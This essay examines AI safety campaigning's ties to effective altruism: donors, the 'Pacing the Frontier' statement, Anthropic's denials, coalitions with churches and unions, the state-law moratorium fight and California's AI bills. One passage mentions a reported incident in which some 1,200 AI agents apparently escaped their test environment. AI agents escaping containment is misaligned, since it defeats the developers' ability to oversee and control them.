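Donors also have reasons to stay anonymous, as the industry's experience shows. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and that the investor Ron Conway regretted giving anything. Their names were public, so colleagues and allies could pressure them. Disclosure can also come late. Building the Future, a newer committee linked to Leading the Future, reported no donations up to 30 September, then spent $400,000 that it must have raised afterwards. On the safety side, Public First gave a further $3 million to a super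 PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws.

Some safety donors have accepted being named. Seven OpenAI employees and one former employee gave to a committee called Guardrails Alliance, according to Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, a Swedish summary of another WIRED report. The largest of these donations, $200,000, came from the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said his research on AI's harms would be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies responsible. Even voters who disagree with him can see where he works and why he gave.

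### Who organised "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible if the world needed one. This was a smaller request than Pirate Wires suggested when it described the statement as a plea for the White House to slow the companies down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording because people could sign without agreeing about extinction or that it was time to slow down.

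The signatories disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quoted a Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely hard and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

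The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argued in October that the statement was part of a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It traced links between EA and two non-profits that had helped to organise the statement, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Some of these links are much stronger evidence than others.

| Link reported by The Stanford Review | Kind of link | Bearing on the statement |
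|---|---|---|
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute fund Encode | Money | Direct, since Encode helped to organise the statement |
| Coefficient Giving provides most of the money for the Forecasting Research Institute, which Guidelight's Page Hedley advises | Money, but to a different organisation | Weak |
| The FTX Future Fund gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director in 2024–25 | Money to a former employer | Very weak, since FTX had collapsed before then |
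| Guidelight's Steven Adler gave to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, one of Public First Action's three super PACs | An organiser's own donation | Shows his politics, not who funds Guidelight |
| Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016 | Acquaintance | Shows an interest in EA |

Only the first row shows money from EA-linked donors going to an organiser of the statement. The Review found no EA donor to Guidelight itself. It tried to connect Adler with Anthropic by calling Anthropic the main funder of the Jobs and Democracy PAC, but Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its $20 million on federal elections. The Review also called Jaan Tallinn the founder and current leader of the Future of Life Institute. The Pro-Human AI Coalition lists Anthony Aguirre as a co-founder of the institute, so Tallinn did not found it alone.

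Much of the rest of the Review's evidence concerns METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the hacking incident at OpenAI and published their report a month after the statement. Both have staff with long histories in EA, and Redwood has taken money from several EA funders. These ties are a fair reason to read their report carefully. The Review also described shared houses, marriages and a past relationship with a convicted FTX executive, but these details don't show whether 1,200 AI agents escaped from their test environment.

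The Review had better evidence of planning in Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X, from an account less than a week old with no followers. Encode's general counsel was among the first three people to share the post. Coxon had plainly arranged publicity beforehand, and may have had help. People who resign in protest often arrange publicity because they want somebody to notice, and that doesn't make their reasons for resigning false.

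The statement meets almost none of the criteria for astroturfing. Its signatories, who included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, were accurately presented as AI company employees, not as ordinary concerned citizens. The organisers weren't hidden either. *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, named Guidelight and Encode on the day of the launch, and the Review took the names of Encode's funders from Encode's public list.

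Mowshowitz argued in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that if such warnings were a marketing scheme, companies would not discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, and worried employees would not feel they had to resign before speaking out. This is a stronger argument against a company plot than against an EA one. It also overstates how silent employees are. Irreplaceable's walkout page quotes Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent while still working there.

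Encode had already learned that a group can be suspected of taking money it has not received. In 2025 OpenAI sent legal demands for documents to Encode and six other non-profits that had criticised it (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the groups' opposition raised questions about who was funding them. The company asked in particular about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, neither of whom appears in the Review's account of Encode's funding. Less than a year later, OpenAI's chief scientist signed a statement that Encode had helped to organise.

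### Anthropic's denials

Anthropic's leaders have tried mildly disavowing effective altruism. In Wired in 2025, Daniela Amodei said that the term was a bit outdated and that she was no expert on it. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was not a theme of the organisation.

Critics on the EA Forum replied by listing Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and had advised Open Philanthropy. Amanda Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, sat with a former managing director of GiveWell on the trust that can exercise significant control over Anthropic. One reader found Daniela Amodei and Holden Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website, where the couple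 had written that they were both excited about effective altruism.

The critics accepted that she didn't have to call herself an effective altruist and Anthropic didn't have to present itself as an EA company. They objected that her answer suggested little connection to EA. She could have said that EA principles motivated many people at the company. Her answer made one critic less confident that Anthropic would be honest about more important things.

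Others defended her, and several readers thought it unkind to use a wedding website against someone. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist called the quotations misleading on their own, but pointed out that journalists look for the most damning thing a person has ever said. The employee thought Anthropic was much closer to EA than almost any other large company, but much further from it than actual EA organisations. That would have been a good answer to give Wired, because it is accurate and leaves a reporter with nothing to uncover.

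Everything Daniela Amodei said in her answer about her own outlook may have been true. People do drop labels, and only she can say which ones she identifies with. But she is married to a founder of GiveWell, so "I'm not the expert" is harder to accept as a full account of what she knew. A politician whose husband runs an oil company could truthfully say she has never drilled a well, and voters would still feel she had left something out.

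The denials have not stopped the press from mentioning the ties. An article in The Standard's *Effective Altruism* opens by reporting that Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement, then turns with a "But" to his former roommate, his sister's marriage and Bankman-Fried's investment. In November 2026 AFP again called him a key figure in EA's early days who now distances himself from it. Reporters would probably have listed these facts whatever he had said, but the denial gave them a contrast to build the story around.

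Hostile writers have ignored the denials. Trump's allies see Amodei as the face of EA's campaign against AI. On the left, Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, described Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" and warned that its IPO would bring the movement billions of dollars. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor similarly expects Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, to distribute much of the industry's new philanthropic money.

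Journalists and opponents are the people least likely to believe a denial, so their reaction doesn't show that Anthropic's denial persuaded nobody. A bank choosing an AI supplier, for example, may have read that Anthropic is not an EA company and accepted it. But an AI safety campaign has to deal with journalists and opponents more than a software company does, so its denials will get at least as much scrutiny.

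### What exposure costs

Experiments on astroturfing give some idea of how people respond to hidden sponsors. Charles Cho and colleagues (2011), in *Astroturfing Global Warming*, had people use websites modelled on either real grassroots groups or corporate front groups. Those who used the front groups' sites became less certain that humans cause global warming, which suggests that the public may not spot a fake. The result is weaker evidence about disclosure, because the two kinds of site also made different arguments, which could have changed people's minds whoever was paying.

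In *Poisoning the Well*, Edward Walker and Andrew Le (2023) found that when people learn of one group's astroturfing, they also trust other advocacy groups less. If the same happens in AI safety, a campaign that hides its funder risks other campaigns' reputations as well as its own. However, neither experiment involved EA, and a foundation that funds warnings about AI may provoke less anger than an oil company that funds doubts about climate change.

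Brookfield Parents could either announce their funder or hide the tie and risk exposure. Announcing it would lose them *c* in support. Hiding it would lose them *c* + *h*, but only if someone found out, which has probability *d*. Hiding the tie therefore loses less support on average only when *d* is below *c*/(*c* + *h*).

Suppose, for example, that *c* is 2 per cent of a group's supporters and *h* is another 6 per cent. The group then loses 8 per cent if it is found out, so secrecy is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 2/8, or 25 per cent. A 10 per cent chance each year becomes 27 per cent over three years, and a campaign for a treaty or a federal law could easily last that long.

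This calculation counts only the group's own losses. Walker and Le's result suggests that exposure might also hurt other AI safety groups. If those groups lost the equivalent of 8 points between them, the total loss would be 16 points, and secrecy would be worth it for the movement only if the chance of exposure were below 12.5 per cent. A director who considers only her own group will therefore hide ties too often. The calculation also leaves out the supporters an open tie might attract, any retaliation against donors, and the wrongness of misleading people.

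If the attacks of September 2026 raised the harm from an open tie to EA from 2 to 4, the threshold would rise from 25 to 40 per cent, and hiding the tie would look more tempting. But the attacks also lead more people to search for hidden ties. The Dossier, Protos and The Stanford Review all searched for connections to EA that few reporters would have looked for in 2021.

The likelihood of discovery depends on what a group is trying to hide. Founders and staff leave traces in company registers, on social media and in colleagues' announcements. Irreplaceable's tie to CAIS was public a day before the group launched. Donors to a 501(c)(4) are much harder to identify. Transformer calculated how much Public First Action's anonymous donors had given but could not name any of them. Some AI safety groups may also have ties to EA that nobody has found. Because only failed attempts at secrecy become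 known, the cases here probably make secrecy look riskier than it is.

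## Whether distance makes wider coalitions possible

AI safety campaigners are too few to pass a law alone. Some hope that churches, unions and parents' groups that would avoid an effective altruist (EA) campaign would join the same campaign under another name. That would work if only the name kept them away, but a union that objects to the campaign's priorities would still object after the name changed.

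### Churches and populist conservatives

Many religious Christians in America distrust AI and see it as a kind of "false god", according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Like safety campaigners, they oppose building a machine to take humanity's place, though a pastor is more likely to talk about idolatry than the probability of extinction.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, has offered religious organisations grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for projects on "the challenges posed by the AGI race". The Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* lists other religious projects FLI has funded, including a Buddhist initiative on AI, a religious coalition in Nigeria and teaching materials for pastors and imams. In October 2024 FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark told a Vatican academy that the Church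 should draw a moral line against the pursuit of "a digital god".

The Dossier objects that secular utilitarians are paying believers to carry a political message, and that EA-linked groups don't share the churches' values and only want to use their moral credibility. The charge would be serious if a church had changed its position after receiving a grant, but The Dossier doesn't name one that did. A pastor who has warned for years against worshipping technology can spend a $50,000 grant on a course about AI without changing his mind. If he had never mentioned AI before the grant, his congregation could reasonably wonder whether the money influenced him. In either case, they should know who paid for the course.

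Some religious leaders have worked openly with FLI. In May 2025 its staff sent journalists an open letter about AI that two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, had written to Trump. Days later Moore and Tegmark shared a panel at a conference that FLI sponsored. In a speech on AI that October, Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Mormon church, said, "We still need effective altruism." The Dossier took this as praise for the movement. Gong may have meant only that people should be altruistic and effective, but he evidently wasn't embarrassed to use the phrase. He might choose his words more carefully after the attacks of September 2026.

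Populist conservatives have fears about AI that don't depend on effective altruists. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reports that Steve Bannon called the industry's leaders "the four horsemen of the apocalypse" on his podcast in June 2025. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen quotes Bannon's ally Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs the Article III Project, as saying that AI "oligarchs" want to steal copyrighted work, harm children for profit and silence conservatives. Fortune reports that most Republicans fear what AI will do to jobs.

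Like safety campaigners, Bannon and the other signatories of the Humans First letter want powerful models to need official approval. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the letter set them against the prevailing view in the White House that light regulation will win the AI race.

The populists' main objection is that a few rich men control the technology. The first "horseman" Bannon named was Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, takes safety more seriously than most. So if a campaign depends on Anthropic's investors, a new name won't solve its problem with Bannon's audience. Following Holly Elmore's advice to stay clear of the AI companies would help more.

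### Parents and unions

Child-safety groups want to stop chatbots from manipulating children and to keep the state laws that protect them. Encode AI, which receives money from EA-linked donors, has signed letters on these laws with Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. None of these groups seems to have minded Encode's funders.

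The two causes need some of the same legal powers. A regulator that can make a company test whether its chatbot encourages suicide could also make it test whether the model helps people build weapons. But a law that keeps children off companion chatbots does nothing about an AI system that escapes from its developer's servers. A safety campaign can easily spend a year helping to pass such a law without achieving any of its own goals.

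Unions want a say in how employers use AI. The American Federation of Teachers has its own "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools. Its leader, Randi Weingarten, told Nguyen (2026, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*) that her union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

Safety campaigners and unions could still want different things. A perfectly obedient AI that replaced every film extra would satisfy a researcher who worried only about losing control of AI, but it would put members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA out of work. A nurses' union might therefore get on better with Nurses for Machine Safety, the invented group that uses the EA label but argues about hospital practice, than with a neutrally named group whose leaflets mention only extinction.

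### AI ethics scholars

AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of workers. People in this field distrust AI companies at least as much as safety campaigners do, but many also distrust effective altruists.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google fired after she co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, made the best-known attack on EA. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, called it an "overwhelmingly white male group" with an alarming amount of influence. She wrote this a month after FTX collapsed, but she thought the scandal had already received plenty of attention. Her complaint was that EA was driving AI research and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. She would have had the same complaint even if every safety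 institute had dropped the EA label. Elmore now says something similar about the people who join Anthropic.

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, raised a more philosophical objection in 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously and want to use evidence to do good, but they reject the expected-value calculations that longtermists use to compare problems.

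They have three complaints about these calculations:

- The probability is a guess. Nobody can toss the coin repeatedly to see how often AI destroys humanity, so researchers ask experts what they think.
- The method favours dangers with short, simple causes. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating, which could leave them unable to prevent a catastrophe. This route to disaster gets less attention because it is hard to model.
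- Rights don't fit into the sum. Someone who believes that the police may never use a racist algorithm won't accept a large enough benefit elsewhere as compensation.

Müller and Spielkamp conclude that the two outlooks are "structurally at odds", because longtermism is built to override concern about present harms. That gives them good reason to refuse an alliance with strict longtermists. They have less reason to refuse one with campaigners who fear for people alive today, though AlgorithmWatch would still want to know where those campaigners got their probabilities. A campaign could answer part of the objection by dropping longtermist arguments, but not by only changing its name.

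In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) tried to measure what safety researchers leave out. She and Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

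Those last figures follow partly from the definitions. The models had to put each paper in a single category, and research on discrimination belonged under ethics, so a paper on racist errors in face recognition could hardly count as a safety paper. A paper that tested whether a chatbot's safeguards work worse for Black users might well have counted, but apparently none appeared in six years. Silva found the same gap outside universities. In most of their published safety policies, leading AI companies say what they will do if a model can help build a biological weapon, but not what they will do if it discriminates. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions.

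Silva traces the gap to EA, longtermism and several related movements, and repeats an argument by Gebru and Émile Torres that these movements have their roots in eugenics. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the usual reply, that this argument lumps together distinct ideas. A person can also want to prevent an AI catastrophe without accepting anything else that early advocates of AI safety believed.

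Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel between AI ethicists and safety researchers relies on stereotypes, in which ethicists care only about bias and regard powerful AI as hype, while safety researchers care only about extinction. Many researchers fit neither description. People on both sides want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals and think competition makes companies careless. An ethicist who publicly agrees with a safety researcher can also persuade colleagues who would ignore the safety researcher.

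But they accept that some of the disagreement is real. Most ethicists think that AI beyond human control is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, while most safety researchers expect it eventually if development continues. The two groups also differ about whom to help first. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while ethicists tend to give priority to people who are already badly off.

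The reaction to FLI's March 2023 letter suggests that these differences matter more than the EA label. FLI didn't publish the letter under the EA name, and more than 30,000 people signed it, but ethics researchers still criticised it for concentrating on speculative dangers and neglecting harm that companies were already doing.

### The campaign against the moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Several separate campaigns had opposed it, and they didn't need to agree on anything else.

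Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy, helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*. The legislators included equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, led another coalition of more than 140 organisations and got over 100,000 people to contact Congress. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* adds the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-right Republicans, and the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

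Senator Ted Cruz, who was steering the clause through the Senate, gave campaigners another argument. He linked the clause to federal money for AI and broadband so that it would comply with the rules for budget bills. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that campaigners then warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband fund, far more than the $500 million set aside for AI. The threat to broadband money gave rural senators with no opinion about AI a reason to care about the clause.

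On Sunday 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the clause's most prominent Republican critic. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the legal research group LawAI found that night that the exemptions might not work, because the revised text protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee had written its law to stop AI from copying singers' voices, so it placed a heavier burden on AI than on anything else. On Monday ARI's coalition made this argument in a letter to Senate leaders.

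Bannon and Davis spent the same day attacking the compromise on Bannon's show. Davis says that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times, and that he urged Trump's staff to keep the president from endorsing the deal. Blackburn withdrew from it that evening. Republican aides and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis had won the fight, and FLI's head of government affairs agreed. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had changed her mind. Demand Progress had mobilised more than thirty times as many people, but Bannon's listeners were Republicans' own supporters and called on the day she withdrew.

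The margin makes the coalition look stronger than it was. With the Democrats united, four Republican votes were enough to remove the clause, and by late evening Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Susan Collins had all come out against it. The other Republicans then had little to gain from defending it, and even Cruz voted with the majority.

Organisations with EA-linked money took part openly. The Dossier says that Coefficient Giving bankrolls ARI. ARI and Encode were among the letter's first four signatories, with Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance. FLI signed further down, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the civil rights organisation NAACP, Greenpeace USA and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

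The letter discussed children, artists and consumers and never mentioned extinction. The organisers may have left it out to keep other members in the coalition, but they had little need to mention it, since most of the laws at risk concerned ordinary harms. Unusually, the safety groups could use their partners' arguments without giving up anything they wanted.

According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz blamed China, the governor of California, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", among others. He didn't blame effective altruists. Either he hadn't noticed them or he thought the others would sound worse to Republican voters. When the industry's allies tried to revive the ban in November 2025, UnHerd (2025) found an equally broad alliance against it, although David Sacks was by then complaining publicly about EA billionaires.

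### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The moratorium's opponents only had to agree on stopping it. FLI then tried the harder task of getting a similar range of groups to agree on what they wanted. After a trial meeting in Manhattan, Tegmark invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. The guests didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. FLI invited nobody from the AI industry because its staff had seen companies take over such discussions.

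*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) contains 33 principles. They include a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe, off-switches for powerful systems, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Others protect children, families, religious practice and personal data. At least 94 per cent of the people at the meeting approved each principle.

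FLI published the declaration in March. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) names supporters including Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows the logos of 42 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. FLI comes fourteenth, ControlAI sixteenth and Pause AI nineteenth, so a visitor sees unions and churches first.

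But FLI was open about its role. It signed the preamble and issued the press release while running an $8 million advertising campaign in five states. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reported that figures in the White House had accused FLI of "doomerism". The unions and churches signed anyway. FLI has EA-linked donors and staff but doesn't campaign under the EA name, so the declaration is good evidence that such a group can openly lead a wide coalition. It can't show whether the same people would have come to a meeting held under the EA name, or whether they would have signed after September 2026.

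The declaration does not mention racial discrimination, copyright or the electricity and water that data centres use. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, recalled quick agreement that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the declaration mentions only weapons of mass destruction. A passage on racism might have driven away some conservatives, though no attendee has said that this is why it was left out. AI ethics scholars could fairly complain that the coalition became broad by dropping their main concern. Even so, Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry who co-founded the AI Now Institute, endorsed the declaration.

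The declaration also doesn't use EA terms such as "extinction" or "existential risk". But it says that AI must not "severely limit humanity's future options", which is a longtermist worry in ordinary English. FLI seems to have kept the concern and dropped the terms, which probably helped it more with a bishop than denying links to EA would have.

Allen said that everyone in New Orleans quickly agreed that AI systems must never become legal persons. That principle would trouble some effective altruists. William MacAskill wants more people to study whether AI systems should have rights. An effective altruist who wants churches as allies may have to leave that question to others, whatever the campaign calls itself.

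FLI's polling suggests that the principles are popular. About four in five Americans agreed with the most popular one, that humanity must stay in control of AI, and 69 per cent agreed with the least popular. These figures somewhat overstate support for the declaration, because people readily agree with a principle when nobody mentions its drawbacks. The signatories may also find it harder to agree with one another when they have to choose between two bills.

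Partners also change the message. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition for the declaration by the campaign group Ekō, opens by attacking Elon Musk and Sam Altman and blames AI for higher energy and healthcare bills. The declaration mentions neither kind of bill. Ekō probably knows what its supporters will sign, but someone who signs because of an electricity bill may not care much about superintelligence.

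### When diverse partners help

In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoffrey Lorenz studied organisations' support for some 4,700 bills in Congress and found that committees were more likely to consider a bill when its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Having more supporters, or supporters who gave more to campaigns, did not make the same difference. A bill that already looks likely to pass may attract a wider range of supporters, so diversity may not explain the whole effect.

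Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) compared lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions did better on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but coalitions of similar groups did better on obscure ones. This is probably because an unlikely alliance impresses politicians when many people are watching, while on a technical question the effort of getting everyone to agree outweighs the benefit. An AI safety group would then want unions and churches beside it in a fight over a national moratorium, but it might do better with a few experts when officials are deciding how companies should report safety test results.

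In *Strange Bedfellows*, a study of lobbying over American welfare policy, Robin Phinney (2017) found that groups representing poor people had little money but could gain influence by working with allies politicians didn't expect them to have. Weingarten expects the declaration to work the same way. She told Nguyen that her union could exert only so much pressure on its own, but that lawmakers would worry if several unions, religious organisations and some conservatives all asked for the same thing.

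A wide coalition impresses politicians because its members seem to have reached the same view independently. If a church, a nurses' union and a police association all support a bill, a senator can reasonably infer that it has support in three parts of the electorate. But if she then learns that one foundation pays for the AI work of all three, she can infer much less from their agreement, even if every member is sincere. Common funding can therefore make a wide coalition less persuasive, and hiding the funding only delays this effect until someone discovers it.

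### Leicht's warning

Some people in AI safety want to go beyond alliances with existing groups and build a popular movement of their own. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warned them against it in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He thinks such a movement would tie policy groups to allies they can't control.

Few voters will march because of a technical argument about losing control of AI, he says, so the organisers will have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment or big companies. Those worries are easier to act on and could soon take over, a version of the drift Matt Reardon fears. The right policies also keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be demanding something unworkable, and its members might see any change as a betrayal. The change would be hard to justify to them because nobody can see the risk of extinction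 fall, whereas road safety campaigners can point to the number of deaths when they switch from seat belts to speed limits.

Leicht also fears guilt by association. Most people know little about AI safety, so they will judge the whole field by its most visible protesters. If a policy institute and a protest group have the same funder, opponents will blame the institute for whatever the protesters do, and the institute will find it hard to look moderate by contrast.

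Leicht's last worry is that organisers would discredit the public support that already exists. He argues that senators listened to the callers in the moratorium fight because they believed the callers' anger was spontaneous. If safety groups had spent the previous year recruiting populist conservatives, the industry could have dismissed the calls as the work of EA donors. PauseAI did campaign against the moratorium, but Leicht thinks its efforts were too small compared with Bannon's for anyone to make this accusation.

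Supporters of a movement have told Leicht that votes count no matter who stirred up the voters. He answers that a politician doesn't need the 5,000 votes of an anti-AI group. He says she listens to the group because she takes it as a sign of a much larger mood, and she will stop listening if she thinks somebody assembled it. But politicians can also learn about that mood from polls, which don't depend on who organised a rally. If most Republicans tell pollsters that they fear for their jobs, exposing the organisers of one group won't make that fear disappear.

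Humans First provides a partial test, because Bannon and dozens of other Trump allies signed its letter two months after The Dossier exposed the group's origins. Those origins did not prevent it from winning support among Trump allies, though the letter might have attracted more senators if the group had had different origins.

The moratorium fight also suggests that uncontrollable allies are not always a liability. No safety group controlled Bannon, who insulted Amodei and others, and he may have done more than any of them to remove the clause. His allies didn't have to answer for him because nobody thought he worked for them. Leicht would say this supports his view, since safety groups had not built Bannon's movement. Leicht is probably right that working with an existing constituency is safer than creating one. Allen made much the same point about the declaration when he told Nguyen that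 nobody could "engineer a pro-human movement".

Leicht would prefer various narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as workers, artists or the young. He cites Encode as a model because it combined a youth identity with work on laws against images of child sexual abuse. He thinks the public wouldn't identify such groups primarily with AI safety, so a scandal in one would do less damage to the others.

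This advantage disappears if safety donors secretly create the groups. An artists' association that exists mainly to provide political cover for AI safety is closer to astroturfing than a march under an AI safety banner is, because onlookers know what the marchers want. Leicht's plan is safer when the artists already have their own organisation and their own dispute with the AI companies, and when the safety group tells them at the first meeting who funds it.

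## Whether the association has changed political results

Opponents of AI safety measures have used the field's ties to effective altruism (EA) in political fights since 2023. They have won some and lost others, and the officials who decided have usually given reasons unrelated to EA. Officials don't always give their real reasons, however, so it helps to ask what else could explain each result.

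### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

Few congressional offices had an AI specialist in 2023, and EA money paid for some of the specialists they did have. That October, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which would help write any law on AI. Critics feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from present harms to remote catastrophes, and would favour licensing rules that protected OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors.

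Horizon did not campaign under the EA name, but a reporter still found its funder. Horizon continued to place fellows afterward. That December Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were also helping to fund a separate group of AI fellows in the Senate. A senator who objected to outside funding on principle would have had to reject both groups.

The access influenced policy. On 30 October 2023, about two weeks after Bordelon's first article, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. Politico later reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long advised the government, had played a key role in the order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work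 on AI and biological threats. According to Politico, RAND staff had discussed whether its ties to EA might damage its reputation for objectivity.

The ties caused more trouble at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that was setting up an AI Safety Institute. In December 2023 leading Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to pay outside groups for safety research. Reporters identified RAND as an intended partner. The lawmakers complained that there had been no open competition and that much AI safety research was self-referential and poorly reviewed. David Krueger and other academics say similar things about the field, and NIST would have had to answer this complaint whoever funded the research.

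The objection to Paul Christiano was more directly about EA. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the new institute. Its unnamed sources feared that his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, still appointed him head of AI safety the following month. Christiano had strong technical qualifications, having helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. A less qualified candidate with the same ties to EA might not have been appointed.

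Donald Trump's election undid far more of this work than the newspaper articles had. He revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it because it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, later took the word "safety" out of the institute's name, complaining of censorship and regulation. Neither explanation mentioned EA. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on his first day, and he would very likely have revoked this one even if no effective altruist had worked on it.

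### SB 1047 and SB 53

California provides a better comparison, because the same state senator sent two AI safety bills to the same governor a year apart. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed his SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Both bills had sponsors with links to EA. (In California, a bill's sponsors are the organisations that help to write and promote it.)

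| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, report incidents | Publish a safety plan, publish reports on new models, report serious incidents |
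| Enforcement | The state could sue over catastrophic harm | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Sponsors | The Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode, Economic Security California | Encode, Economic Security California, the Secure AI Project |
| Anthropic's position | Thought the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |

Opponents of SB 1047 often brought up its origins. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had taken money from Open Philanthropy, and critics in the technology industry presented the bill as a project of effective altruists and "doomers". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed it on think tanks that were, in his view, deluded and promoting an imaginary existential risk.

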